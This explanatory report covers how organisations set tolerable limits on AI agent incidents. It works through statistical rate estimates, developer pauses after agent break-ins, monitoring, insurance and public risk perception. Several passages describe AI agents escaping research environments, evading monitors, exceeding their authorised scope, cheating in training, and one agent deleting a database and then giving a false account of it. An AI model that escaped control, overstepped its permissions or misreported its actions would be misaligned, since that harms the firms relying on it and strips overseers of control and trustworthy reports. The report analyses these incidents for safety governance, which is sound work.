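**highest tolerated number of losses of at least x per year = $100,000 / x**

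In three years, the firm has recorded nine agent incidents that cost at least $10,000, one of which cost more than $100,000. A pricing agent then makes an error that costs $2 million.

| Loss of at least | Limit per year | Estimate before the error | Estimate after the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | 10 | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| $100,000 | 1 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| $1 million | 0.1 | 0.038 | 0.115 |
| $10 million | 0.01 | 0.008 | 0.023 |

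The first two rows are the number of incidents divided by three years. This doesn't work for losses of $1 million or more, because the firm had recorded none. By the rule of three, the true rate could still have been as high as one a year, ten times the limit. The firm therefore starts from an estimate based on its near misses, 0.05 a year, and gives this the same weight as ten years of data:

**estimated rate = (0.5 + incidents observed) / (10 + 3)**

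The 0.5 is the number of incidents the initial estimate implies over ten years. With no incidents observed, the formula gives 0.038, and with one it gives 0.115, which is above the limit. For the last row, the firm assumes that losses of $10 million are a fifth as common as losses of $1 million, which matches the tail exponent of 0.7 that Maillart and Sornette estimated for data breaches. This estimate also rises above its limit, although no loss of that size has occurred.

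One incident has tripled the estimate, but the firm can't be sure that its true rate is too high. If it models its uncertainty with a gamma distribution, the usual choice for such rates, the probability that the rate of losses of $1 million or more exceeds the limit rises from 11% to 46%. The firm should decide in advance how to use these figures. After the error, it would have to act under a rule based on the best estimate, but not under one that requires action above a 50% probability. With a 10% threshold, it would have had to act before the error.

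Because the limit is per year, not per task, the firm could exceed it just by using agents more. If it tripled its use of agents at the same incident rate per task, losses of at least $100,000 would rise from 0.67 to 2 a year, twice the limit.

### Risk thresholds for frontier AI

Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) argue in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* that developers should state how much risk is too much. For example, a developer might decide that a new model must not raise the yearly probability of a cyberattack costing over $500 million by more than one percentage point.

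The main argument for a risk threshold is that it directly limits risk, which is what people care about. Developers more often use capability thresholds, which describe what a model can do, such as finding and exploiting unknown flaws in well-defended systems. But a capable model with strong safeguards may be less dangerous than a weaker one without them. Risk thresholds let a developer compare different dangers and spend its safety budget where it will do the most good. Setting the limit early also makes it harder for a developer to persuade itself, just before a launch, that whatever risk it has found is acceptable.

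One objection is that the estimates are too uncertain. Even for data breaches, with thousands of cases on record, reasonable models give very different estimates for the most extreme ones. If a regulator's limit fell between two such estimates, whether a company complied would depend on which model was used, and the company might well be the one choosing it. Aviation regulators face a similar problem with software. They require more rigorous development and testing where a programming error would be more dangerous, rather than asking manufacturers for the probability of an error.

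Koessler and colleagues accept much of this. They recommend that developers define risk thresholds, use them to help set capability thresholds, and base decisions mainly on the capability thresholds. In the cyberattack example, suppose 20 criminal groups would use the model each year. To keep the total increase below one percentage point, the model could raise each group's chance of success by at most about 0.05 percentage points. Experts would then judge which test results indicate that much help and set the capability threshold there. Their judgement is still uncertain, but they make it once, in the open, and before they know how the new model performs.

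The objection is a good reason not to treat an estimate as proof that a model is safe, but a weaker reason not to state a limit. This is because a developer that releases a model has already decided the risk is acceptable, even if it hasn't put a number on that risk.

Most current frameworks set capability thresholds without a matching limit on probability. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two levels, High and Critical. OpenAI doesn't deploy a model at the High level until it has "sufficiently minimized" the associated risks, and at the Critical level it must also do this during development. An internal advisory group recommends safeguards, the company's leaders approve or reject them, and a board committee oversees the decisions. The framework gives figures for severity, such as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but leaves the leaders to judge how unlikely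 those harms must be for the risks to count as "sufficiently minimized". OpenAI wrote a separate *Frontier Governance Framework* for its duties in the EU and California, which may define catastrophic risk differently.

The EU's Code of Practice calls for signatories to define measurable risk tiers based on capabilities, with risk estimates optional. Safety policies also commonly include commitments to halt development if dangerous capabilities appear before adequate safeguards do, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. But in February 2026 Anthropic dropped a pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026).

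### What developers paused, and how they resumed

OpenAI's first pause came immediately after the Hugging Face intrusion. As it explains in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), it stopped its most advanced models from running in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It then checked each type of work separately before letting that work resume. Several further pauses followed at OpenAI and Anthropic.

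| What stopped | Stated condition or preparation for resuming | Latest known position |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's reinforcement learning on models meant for release | Stronger, tested research environments and wider monitoring | Paused for two weeks in the summer |
| OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run | More evidence of alignment from smaller runs | Started again on 28 August |
| OpenAI's training, evaluation and tool use with its most capable models | Attempts by agents to break out, followed by repairs; no live internet access | Resumed on 1 October after 11 days |
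| Release of OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Astra | More time to meet safety standards | Still held back on 18 November |
| Anthropic's external cyber evaluations of unreleased models | Partners commit to new safety practices | Resumed by 31 August |
| Anthropic's internal cyber evaluations | Automatic blocking of escape attempts, a search of recent transcripts and stronger isolation | Resumed by 31 August |
| Anthropic's higher-risk reinforcement learning environments | Automatic monitoring, with manual review of some environments | Mostly resumed by 31 August |

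Reinforcement learning trains a model by trial and error, rewarding it for completing tasks. A model can learn to cheat this way, and according to Fortune (2026), both companies named their training environments as part of the problem. In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI gives the August date for its largest run.

OpenAI paused frontier model training for 11 days after a model in training gained limited internet access on 20 September. It then had teams of agents try to escape from its research systems. The agents found previously unknown flaws and reached the live internet, and OpenAI made repairs before resuming training. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes OpenAI's conclusion that it had found no route that agents could "trivially exploit while concealing their activity from our monitors". This is evidence that the monitors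 worked, but because the conclusion covers only trivial exploits, it does not show how often a determined agent would succeed.

GPT-6.1 Astra is the clearest case of a developer withholding a product because of how it behaved. The model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope, according to Reuters (2026) in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) still cited it as an example of a model the company was holding back until it could meet its standards. OpenAI hasn't said how often the model exceeded its scope, or what rate it would accept before release.

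Anthropic described its pauses in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Before testing unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards, outside partners now have to agree to isolate the test from the internet by default, check that the task is solvable, tell the model what is off limits, and have a monitor end any run that goes out of scope. They must also agree to ask the model to try to escape from the test environment, under close supervision, before the evaluation begins. Anthropic later acknowledged that its pre-release audits had given no warning of misalignment as severe as that in its incidents, and it has added tests for this behaviour. Even so, passing those audits would be weak grounds for resuming work.

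Organisations also pause work for reasons other than incidents. In April, before its agents' break-ins came to light, Anthropic stopped changes to its training environments for about a month and flagged more than 10% of those in use for faults. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that by December Anthropic had also delayed the initial training of new models by six weeks, and that it told TechCrunch this decision was unrelated to any security incidents.

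### Whether a numerical limit governed these decisions

The companies publish many numbers in their accounts, but no limit on the probability or severity of an incident. OpenAI's most specific rule gives staff 30 minutes to show conclusively that an alarm is false when its monitoring system finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. Fortune describes this pause as automatic, but OpenAI's own wording leaves it to its teams to act. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, OpenAI has since built a control that can stop a research workload's output within 35 seconds of an instruction.

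These limits are useful. Under the 30-minute rule, the default is to stop when nobody knows what has happened, which is right for an event that could get worse quickly. But the rule only limits how long a suspected incident can continue and doesn't set how many incidents OpenAI will accept.

A developer that pauses for a fixed period still needs a limit on risk. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports former OpenAI board member Helen Toner's view that pacing AI development means taking enough time to meet reasonable safety standards, not waiting for a set period. Axios adds that market pressure may affect how long developers wait. If outsiders could check the standard, they could more easily tell whether a company had resumed because it was ready or because a competitor was catching up.

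The lack of a number matters more when a developer resumes work than when it stops. A developer doesn't need a reliable incident rate to stop after its agents have broken into another company. But when work resumes, outsiders can't tell how much risk remains. They don't know, for instance, how many escape attempts OpenAI made after its repairs. If agents had made 3,000 independent attempts without success, the rule of three would put their success rate below one in 1,000 per attempt, at least for the kinds of attack they tried.

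Independent checks are also incomplete. In October, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, disclosed weaknesses they had found in OpenAI's internal systems during an earlier pilot review. OpenAI told them it had repaired all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the two organisations hadn't verified the repairs, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

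The three US agencies' voluntary practices, published two weeks after OpenAI resumed training, advise operators to start or resume work only when their leadership is satisfied with the risk, National Law Review reports. They don't set a numerical limit on risk. Before resuming, an operator should verify its containment, show that the new controls would have caught the incident, and document the risk it has accepted. Replaying the incident is a good test of one repair, but a system can pass it and still be vulnerable to a different failure. The record of accepted risk would be a natural place for a numerical estimate.

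OpenAI is also working on safety cases, structured arguments backed by evidence that a system is safe enough for a particular use. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, OpenAI argues that developers should have to produce safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It calls full safety cases an aspiration and admits that matching the rigour of aviation or nuclear power will be difficult. By November, OpenAI required a safety review before a model could move from research to internal use, and before it could move from internal use to release.

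OpenAI's decision to train models without live internet access illustrates the duty to reduce risk where practicable. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, had doubted that the benefits would justify the cost for one company acting alone, and thought that researchers would practically have to work inside the data centres. In October OpenAI announced a cheaper solution, training models on stored copies of web pages and simulated websites. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI θα εκπαιδεύει τα προηγμένα μοντέλα της χωρίς πρόσβαση στο διαδίκτυο* (2026) adds that Anthropic had begun to restrict its newest models' access two weeks earlier. A precaution that looks grossly disproportionate in September may therefore be reasonable by October. Precautions still use resources, and OpenAI estimates that its monitoring takes computing power equal to about 20% of that used to run the models it monitors.

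Around the start of December, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed common standards with limits on how far AI systems may exceed human abilities. Developers would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards each time their models were about to pass a set level. The company favours perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, as one basis for these levels. This would set a numerical limit on capability rather than risk. Two models with the same perplexity could cause incidents at very different rates if only one had internet access. InfoCom reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that perplexity values are hard to compare between laboratories and miss gains from step-by-step reasoning. The proposal leaves open who would enforce the limits.

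### Firms that use agents, and their insurers

Most firms that use agents can't pause a model's training, but they can limit what it may do in their own systems. Surveys suggest that many are not ready to do so. ITPro's *88% of UK firms have had an "agentic security incident"* describes a poll by ServiceNow, which sells software for managing agents. ServiceNow asked cybersecurity leaders whether their firm had experienced an agent-related security incident in the past year, and 88% of UK firms reported one. ITPro doesn't give the question's exact wording or define an incident, so it's unclear whether a blocked command would count.

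The 88% is a share of firms, not a rate per agent. About half of the firms ran between 100 and 999 agents, and 38% ran more. If every firm had the same Poisson rate, 88% with at least one incident would imply an average of 2.1 incidents per firm a year, or about one per 240 agents at a firm with 500. The same figure could therefore look alarming as a share of firms but fairly low as a rate per agent. Judging whether the risk is tolerable also requires knowing how severe the incidents were.

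In a separate survey by Salt Labs, the research arm of a security company, nearly half of respondents had observed an agent take an action that its users had not intended or authorised. ServiceNow's figure for security incidents is higher, even though such incidents sound like a narrower category, but it may also include attacks on agents. Differences in wording and in who answered could account for much of the gap, and both companies benefit if buyers worry about agents.

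The other answers in ServiceNow's survey are more useful for setting limits. Only 53% of security teams had a full and accurate record of the agents in production, and 24% had found agents that nobody had registered. Firms can't apply a limit per agent if they don't know how many agents they have. Three-quarters said they had a complete map of what their agents could access, but only 31% could monitor them in real time. Only 36% said they could contain an incident within 24 hours, so a 24-hour impact tolerance would be too ambitious for most of them if containment had to come before recovery.

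Permissions are the most direct remedy. Fewer than half of the security teams build security into an agent's design, and ServiceNow warns that firms often add permissions and other controls afterwards. The US practices recommend giving each agent the least access it needs and letting it contact only approved network addresses. A firm could link these permissions to its risk limit. For example, an agent might have to ask before making payments above $1,000. If it made one unrequested deletion, it might lose access to live databases until someone found the cause.

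Insurers limit their risk by choosing what to cover. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked American regulators for permission to offer policies that exclude AI-related liabilities, although AIG said it had no plans to use the exclusions at that time. Verisk, which writes standard wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies from January 2026. The broadest removes cover for injury, property damage and advertising claims that arise from generative AI. A narrower one removes cover only for claims such as defamation and copyright infringement in advertising.

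Insurers often worry most about many customers claiming at once. An executive at the insurance broker Aon told the Financial Times that the industry could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million at one company, but not a mistake by an AI provider that caused 1,000 or 10,000 losses. Because many policies can depend on the same model, an insurer needs to limit how much of its business relies on any one provider, as well as how much each policy pays.

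Other insurers have offered explicit cover for AI. Since 2024 the cyber insurer Coalition has offered wording that includes security failures caused by AI. Ordinary cyber policies often require unauthorised access or a security failure, but an agent like Replit's may do damage with valid credentials. Coalition's wording helps to clarify whether such incidents are covered. In 2025 Armilla, a start-up, began to sell cover from insurers at Lloyd's of London for legal claims over AI tools that underperform. The cover pays only if the tool's performance has fallen below what the insurer originally expected, so a chatbot whose accuracy fell from 95% to 85% might qualify, but one that had always made some mistakes would not.

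National Law Review expects the US agencies' definition of a control incident to appear in contracts and insurance questionnaires. This could give insurers more comparable data, but a firm might hesitate to record an incident that would raise its premium.

### Tolerance-based monitoring

Armilla's condition depends on a change from a baseline, not on whether any error occurs. Gomez and colleagues propose a similar principle, tolerance-based monitoring, for continuous AI harms. Banks already monitor fraud this way. They expect some fraud every month, so they don't treat each case as an emergency, but they escalate when losses exceed a set tolerance. For AI, Gomez and colleagues suggest acting when there is a sudden rise above the baseline or a sustained increase, or when a particular kind of harm crosses its threshold.

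A control chart, a method from factory quality control, can detect such a change. If incidents follow a Poisson distribution, the standard deviation of the count is the square root of its expected value, μ. A common alarm limit is three standard deviations above the expected value:

**upper limit = μ + 3 × √μ**

A company that expects 4 incidents in a month with 20,000 tasks would have an upper limit of 4 + 3 × √4 = 10. A count of 11 or more would raise an alarm. By chance alone, this would happen in about 0.3% of months, or once in 29 years. If the company's use of agents grows, the expected number and the limit have to rise with it:

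| Month | Tasks | Expected incidents | Upper limit | Observed incidents | Alarm? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20,000 | 4 | 10.0 | 7 | No |
| 2 | 30,000 | 6 | 13.3 | 9 | No |
| 3 | 60,000 | 12 | 22.4 | 15 | No |
| 4 | 60,000 | 12 | 22.4 | 24 | Yes |

The 15 incidents in the third month are consistent with the old rate per task, even though there were only 7 in the first. The 24 in the fourth month are more than that rate would plausibly produce, so the company should look for a cause, such as a new model or wider permissions.

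This chart can be slow to detect a moderate change. If the incident rate doubled at 20,000 tasks a month, the company would expect 8 incidents a month, and the chance of an alarm in any one month would be only 18%. Over three months, the chance of at least one alarm would be 46%. Applying the same formula to the three-month total gives a limit of 22.4 and raises the chance of detection to 61%. Companies can use both rules, but this produces a few more false alarms.

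Severity needs its own chart, because incidents might become more harmful without becoming more frequent. Suppose there are normally 4 incidents a month and one in ten costs more than $10,000, which is an average of 0.4 a month. The upper limit for these costly incidents is 0.4 + 3 × √0.4 = 2.3, so three in one month would raise an alarm even if the total were still 4.

Agent failures also tend to cluster, which makes false alarms more frequent than the Poisson model predicts. Too many false alarms can teach people to ignore a monitor. In Anthropic's training environments, human reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false positives. A company could reduce false alarms by grouping incidents with the same cause and basing its limits on the variation it has observed. Better detection can also trigger an alarm, so the company should first check whether it has changed how it searches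 for incidents.

Gomez and colleagues acknowledge that too few AI incidents are on record to provide reliable baselines. They recommend agreeing on categories of harm first, then monitoring continuously, and only then setting tolerances. Developers would probably have to combine their data, because if each chose its own baseline, the same increase might trigger action at one company but not at another.

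A baseline describes what is normal, which may not be tolerable. If an agent deleted one customer database every month, a control chart would never raise an alarm. A company therefore also needs an absolute limit, based on what its customers and others at risk would accept.

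## How the public responds to incidents

An organisation that wants to base its limit on what other people would accept needs to know how they judge incidents, and people consider more than frequency and harm. The Medicare breach did little damage, yet Australia's prime minister called it unacceptable in a speech to the United Nations, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Australia data breach reinforces PM Albanese's AI safeguards push* (2026). Researchers have studied such reactions for more than fifty years, at first largely to explain attitudes to nuclear power.

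### Voluntary and involuntary risks

Chauncey Starr, an American engineer, tried to work out acceptable risk from what people already put up with. In *Social Benefit versus Technological Risk* (1969), he compared the deaths per hour of exposure from various activities with their benefits in dollars. He concluded that, for the same benefit, people accept about 1,000 times as much risk from something they choose to do, such as skiing, as from something they can't easily avoid, such as electricity generation. He also found that acceptable risk rose roughly with the cube of the benefit:

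**acceptable risk ∝ benefit³**

An activity with twice the benefit could therefore carry eight times the risk.

Starr's method treats behaviour as consent. It assumes that people knew the risks, had alternatives and were content with the result, none of which accident statistics can show. Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1980), in *Facts and Fears*, doubted that involuntariness itself matters so much. Involuntary risks also tend to be less fairly shared and more likely to kill many people at once, and people may be objecting to those features instead. Regulators have used a much smaller factor than Starr's. Britain's Health and Safety Executive sets a limit for risks imposed on the public that is ten times as strict as its limit for workers.

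The distinction between voluntary and involuntary risk is still useful for agents, because one event can involve both. Lemkin chose to test Replit's agent, but the executives whose records it deleted presumably had no say in that decision.

### Dread and unfamiliarity

Fischhoff, Slovic and colleagues asked people directly what they would accept. For *How safe is safe enough?* (1978), they recruited 76 people through the League of Women Voters in Oregon. Participants rated either the risks or the benefits of 30 activities and technologies. They then estimated how many times safer each would have to be, or how many times riskier it could be, and rated it on nine characteristics, such as whether people take the risk voluntarily. The researchers calculated:

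**acceptable risk = perceived risk / number of times safer it would have to be**

Two factors, dread and unfamiliarity, accounted for most of the variation in the nine characteristics. Dread was high for risks that seemed catastrophic, fatal and instinctively frightening. Unfamiliarity was high for risks that were new, poorly understood or slow to cause harm.

Fox-Glassman and Weber (2016), in *What makes risk acceptable?*, repeated the study in August 2013 with 75 Americans recruited online. People ranked the risks in nearly the same order as before (a correlation of 0.83), and dread had more influence. Four of the 30 items show how perceived risk and tolerance can differ. The last column comes from the 33 participants who had rated risks.

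| Item | Perceived risk (lowest item = 10) | Dread (1 to 7) | Control (1 = none, 7 = full) | Times safer it would have to be |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handguns | 77 | 4.4 | 4.9 | 1.1 |
| Nuclear power | 64 | 5.3 | 2.2 | 2.5 |
| Motor vehicles | 50 | 2.6 | 4.4 | 7.9 |
| Skiing | 29 | 2.2 | 5.1 | 12.1 |

These participants saw handguns as the greatest risk but wanted almost no reduction in it, while they wanted skiing to be 12 times safer. Most Americans probably don't want skiing to be that much safer, and a few extreme answers may have had a large effect in so small a group. But across the activities, perceived risk was only weakly related to how much safer people wanted an activity to be. In 1978, people wanted larger reductions in the risks they rated higher, with correlations of 0.66 and 0.75 in the two groups. In 2013, the correlations were 0.25 and 0.19, and neither was significant.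 The 1978 finding that people accept more risk from more beneficial activities also did not replicate.

Involuntariness and lack of control had a correlation of 0.80 across the 30 items in 2013. This supports the doubt about Starr's factor, since it is hard to tell from a study of this kind which of the two people dislike. Another critic, the Swedish psychologist Lennart Sjöberg, objected that the method's high correlations come partly from averaging over participants. When he looked at individuals, the standard characteristics explained only about a fifth of the variation in perceived risk.

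AI agents were not on the list. They would probably score high on unfamiliarity, and outsiders would have little control over what an agent does to them. A deleted database does not cause the dread that a meltdown does, but people may associate it with something they do dread. In an ABC News, Washington Post and Ipsos poll published in October 2026, 33% of Americans saw a high risk that the growth of AI would lead to human extinction, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*.

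### Accidents as signals

*Perception of Risk* (Slovic, 1987) explains why the public's response to an accident depends on more than the number of deaths. A train crash may kill many people and cause little disturbance beyond the victims' families and friends, because people understand trains. A small accident in an unfamiliar system can have huge consequences if people take it as a sign of worse to come. The reactor accident at Three Mile Island killed nobody at the time, but it led to stricter regulation and stronger opposition to nuclear power around the world.

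The Medicare breach had a similar effect on a smaller scale. The Greek news site Dnews explains that the government took it seriously mainly because it could foreshadow far worse attacks. This can be a sensible reaction, since an agent might well get into a more important government server in a similar way.

People can also generalize too broadly from an incident. In 13 experiments, Longoni, Cian and Kyung (2023) told participants about a mistake by a government AI system or by a government employee. Participants were more inclined to expect the same failure from another AI system than from another employee. This is reasonable for two copies of one model, because they share the same weaknesses. It's less reasonable for products from different developers, and people may trust a careful developer less because of a careless competitor's incident.

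### How people lose and regain trust

Slovic also argued that trust is easier to destroy than to create. *Perceived Risk, Trust, and Democracy* (1993) reports a study in which 103 students rated how 45 invented news items about a local nuclear plant would affect their trust in its managers. Bad news, such as falsified records, affected trust much more than good news, such as a year without safety problems. One piece of good news did have a strong effect, a report that a board of local residents and environmentalists had legal authority to shut the plant down.

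Later studies qualify this asymmetry between bad and good news. White and Eiser (2005) found that it depends partly on how specific the news is, and a falsified record is more specific than a general policy of good management. Poortinga and Pidgeon (2004) surveyed people in Britain about genetically modified food. Bad news again had more effect overall, but people with firm opinions tended to interpret events to fit what they already thought. The students in Slovic's study were also predicting how they would react to imaginary news. Lemkin's trust in Replit collapsed overnight but partly returned within days.

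Because of the asymmetry, a long period without reported incidents may do little to repair a developer's reputation after one bad incident. This may be fair if outsiders can't check how hard the developer has searched for incidents. Giving outsiders real authority, as the residents' board had, addresses that problem more directly.

### Reactions to machine error

People may also judge a mistake differently because a machine made it. The best-known evidence is *Algorithm Aversion* by Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015). Participants in five experiments could earn money from accurate forecasts, for example of how well business students had performed. They first saw how accurate a statistical model was, how accurate a person was, both, or neither, and then chose whether to rely on the model or a person. Those who had seen the model make mistakes were less likely to choose it, even if they had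 also seen it do better than the person. This preference cost them money, because human forecasts had 15% to 29% more error in the student tasks and over 90% more in tasks about air travel.

Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) found that people gave more weight to advice when they thought it came from an algorithm, at least when they hadn't seen the algorithm fail, so the public's reaction to incidents is not a general dislike of machines. Dietvorst and colleagues (2018) found that people were much more willing to use an imperfect model if they could adjust its forecasts, even slightly. A company could therefore increase trust in its agent by adding an approval button, but the agent would be no more trustworthy if users clicked the button without reading.

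Awad and colleagues (2020) found that people blamed the driver more than the automated system in described crashes where the two shared control of a car and both made mistakes. If people judge AI agents the same way, a user who approved a destructive command might take most of the criticism for a fault that the developer could have prevented.

People's reactions to bad forecasts and car crashes are an imperfect guide to how they will react to agents' errors. A user who gets a bad forecast soon learns that it was wrong, but an agent's error may stay hidden, or the agent may give a false account of it, as Replit's did. A more direct experiment would describe to participants the same deletion by an agent and by a human contractor, vary whether the customer received an honest explanation, and measure how much access participants would grant next time.

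### Polls before and after the July disclosures

OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed their agents' break-ins in the second half of July 2026. The clearest comparison of public opinion before and after the disclosures comes from Quinnipiac University, which asked American adults whether AI would do more good or more harm in their day-to-day lives. The share answering "more harm than good" was 44% in April 2025 and 55% in March 2026 (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026), then 53% in September 2026 (Quinnipiac University Poll, *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

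The March poll surveyed 1,397 adults from 19 to 23 March (Newsmax, *Quinnipiac Poll*, 2026), and the September poll surveyed 1,202 from 24 to 27 September (Al-Ahed News, *Poll Finds Most Americans Concerned About AI's Potential Threat to Humanity*). Their margins of error, 3.3 and 3.5 points, combine to √(3.3² + 3.5²) = 4.8 points, so the true change could be anything from a fall of about 7 points to a rise of about 3. The 11-point rise came before the disclosures.

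In a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 adults that ended on 20 September 2026, 39% said AI is having a negative effect on society. That was up from 36% in August and the highest share since the poll first asked the question in March, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Poll* gives a margin of error of 3 points, so chance could explain the rise from August. If the rise was real, the incidents were only one possible cause. By then a researcher had also publicly quit Anthropic over the danger of extinction, and 69% of respondents had followed news of AI companies calling for a slowdown.

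Both series concern AI in general, and neither allows a before-and-after comparison of opinion on agents or their security. CBS News and YouGov also polled Americans in May and September, but on different questions. The most relevant results therefore describe a single moment:

| Poll in 2026 | Sample | Subject of the question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| co/efficient, 2–4 May | 1,566 registered voters | Which of eight companies they trust most to develop AI responsibly | 59% none or unsure; Google first with 10% |
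| Reuters/Ipsos, 17–20 September | 1,277 adults | Whether AI companies have gone far enough to prevent serious harm | 73% worry that they have not |
| Quinnipiac, 24–27 September | 1,202 adults | Trust in the leaders of AI companies | 74% not much or none |
| Quinnipiac, 24–27 September | 1,202 adults | Which is more concerning, people using AI for harm or autonomous agents doing harm | 52% people, 33% agents |
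| ABC/Post/Ipsos, published in October | US adults | Risk of AI hacking secure computer systems | 73% high |
| AP-NORC, published in October | US adults | Importance of the government keeping AI under human control | About 80% extremely or very important |

The first result comes from Veleonis' *America's AI Leaders Built the Case for Scale Before Earning Public Trust* (2026), a consultancy's press release, and the last comes from the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026).

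Much of the distrust in September predates the incidents. In July 2023, 82% of 1,001 American voters said they didn't trust technology executives to regulate AI, according to Axios' *Exclusive poll* (2023). The think tank that commissioned the poll favours a cautious approach to AI. The Quinnipiac result on agents suggests that the public is more worried about misuse than about control incidents, even two months after the Hugging Face disclosure.

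The answer options in a poll affect the results as much as events do. In the ABC poll, nearly everyone answered either "good" or "bad", and 57% said AI was bad for society. Gallup (2026) also let people say that AI does equal amounts of harm and good; 52% chose this and 39% said it does more harm, up from 31% in 2025. Comparing the ABC figure with Gallup's would suggest a large change in opinion where there may have been none.

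### Continued use as evidence of acceptance

People often keep using a technology they say they distrust. Quinnipiac found that the share of Americans who used AI for research rose from 37% to 51% between April 2025 and March 2026, while the share who trusted its information most or almost all of the time went from 22% to 21%. Information Age's *Australians may love genAI, but we don't trust it* reports that ChatGPT had 10.5 million users in Australia by June 2026, but OpenAI had entered the 20 least trusted companies in a Roy Morgan survey. In a separate survey by Australia's privacy regulator, only 4% said AI companies deserved their trust.

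These figures mostly cover chatbots and predate the July disclosures. ServiceNow's survey of UK firms is more relevant, since most of the firms that reported an agent-related security incident were evidently still running agents when they answered.

People who keep using agents may not find the risk tolerable, because a firm may adopt agents only because its competitors have. Starr would have inferred that they do find it tolerable, on the grounds that what people do is better evidence of their views than what they tell a pollster. Suppose that agents don't increase total sales, but a firm that uses them takes $5 million of business from a rival that doesn't. Suppose also that incidents cost each firm using agents $2 million (these numbers are invented). The table shows one firm's gain or loss.

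| | Rival does not use agents | Rival uses agents |
|---|---|---|
| Firm does not use agents | $0 | −$5 million |
| Firm uses agents | +$3 million | −$2 million |

Each firm is $3 million better off using agents, whatever its rival does. Both therefore adopt them and lose $2 million each, although both would prefer that neither used agents. An observer who saw every firm in the industry using agents might wrongly conclude that they all considered the risk worth taking. If agents also saved each firm $4 million in labour, adoption would be worthwhile for both, but the observer would see the same behaviour.

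Employees have even less choice about using AI. In March, 32% of American workers used it in their jobs, according to The Decoder's *Americans are using AI more than ever while trusting it less*, but that figure doesn't separate those who wanted to use it from those whose managers expected them to. An employee who thinks an agent is unsafe may still use it to keep up with colleagues, particularly if the employer would bear any loss from an incident.

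Better evidence of what risk people accept would come from users who know about an incident, can easily switch to an alternative and would suffer the harm themselves. It would also help to know what access these users give their agents, because someone who keeps using a coding agent but no longer gives it access to a live database has not accepted the old risk.

### Harm and concealment in the Cruise case

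The suspension of Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, helps to distinguish anger about harm from anger about how a company reports it. On 2 October 2023, a car driven by a person hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car also hit her and stopped, then dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over. She survived with serious injuries.

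Cruise met California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) the next day. According to the DMV, the video it saw ended with the first stop, and Cruise didn't mention the dragging. Cruise maintained that it had shown the full video. The DMV learned of the dragging from another agency, obtained the full recording on 13 October, and suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. A law firm hired by Cruise later reported that staff had tried to play the whole video to officials but connection problems had probably interfered, and that nobody had pointed out the dragging. The firm criticised Cruise's leadership and its "us versus them" attitude to regulators, but found no proof of intent to mislead.

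In its order suspending Cruise, the DMV said both that the cars weren't safe and that the company had misrepresented safety information. The DMV had let Cruise continue for three weeks after a collision it knew about, but that timing alone doesn't show that concealment caused the suspension, because the dragging was also additional harm and new evidence that the software was dangerous. Harm alone can lead to a suspension. After an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in March 2018, the state's governor suspended Uber's testing within about a week, without accusing the company of hiding anything.

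Cruise's later penalties were for poor disclosure, not for hitting the pedestrian. In 2024 it agreed to pay the federal road safety regulator $1.5 million over incomplete crash reports, and a $500,000 criminal fine for a false report. Its competitor Waymo kept operating in San Francisco and received permission to expand in March 2024, so the state treated the problem as specific to Cruise. General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis that December, but it cited the cost and growing competition, so the crash may not have been decisive.

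Australia likewise objected to both the breach and how OpenAI reported it. Albanese condemned the breach, and Dnews reports that he also called it unacceptable that OpenAI had sent its notice to a general contact address. Nothing published shows that OpenAI meant to hide the breach. Still, a company can improve how it notifies governments even when it is too late to prevent a breach.

### Whose tolerance should count

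If people fear some risks far more than the evidence warrants, a government has to decide whether to base its limits on public opinion or expert judgment.

The argument for letting experts set safety priorities is that following public fear can lead to more deaths. Tengs and Graham (1996) examined 185 life-saving measures in the United States and estimated that spending the same money on the most cost-effective ones would save about 60,000 more lives a year. Stephen Breyer, later a Supreme Court justice, proposed that a body of expert civil servants, with some protection from political pressure, set such priorities. A 1980 article in the Cato Institute's archive argues that pursuing absolute safety is self-defeating because it makes a society poorer, which shortens people's lives. It describes a "General Custer Syndrome", in which governments act quickly, whatever the consequences, and think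 afterwards. Similarly, banning AI agents after a frightening but harmless incident might leave a hospital using a manual process that harms more patients.

Slovic argued for giving the public's view more weight. People may know a risk's death rate and still object because they didn't choose the risk, can't control it or get nothing in return. An expert on death rates has no special authority to judge whether a risk is fair. Cole and Withey (1981), in *Perspectives on Risk Perceptions*, doubted that researchers could identify a socially acceptable threshold. If they can't, the limit would have to be set politically.

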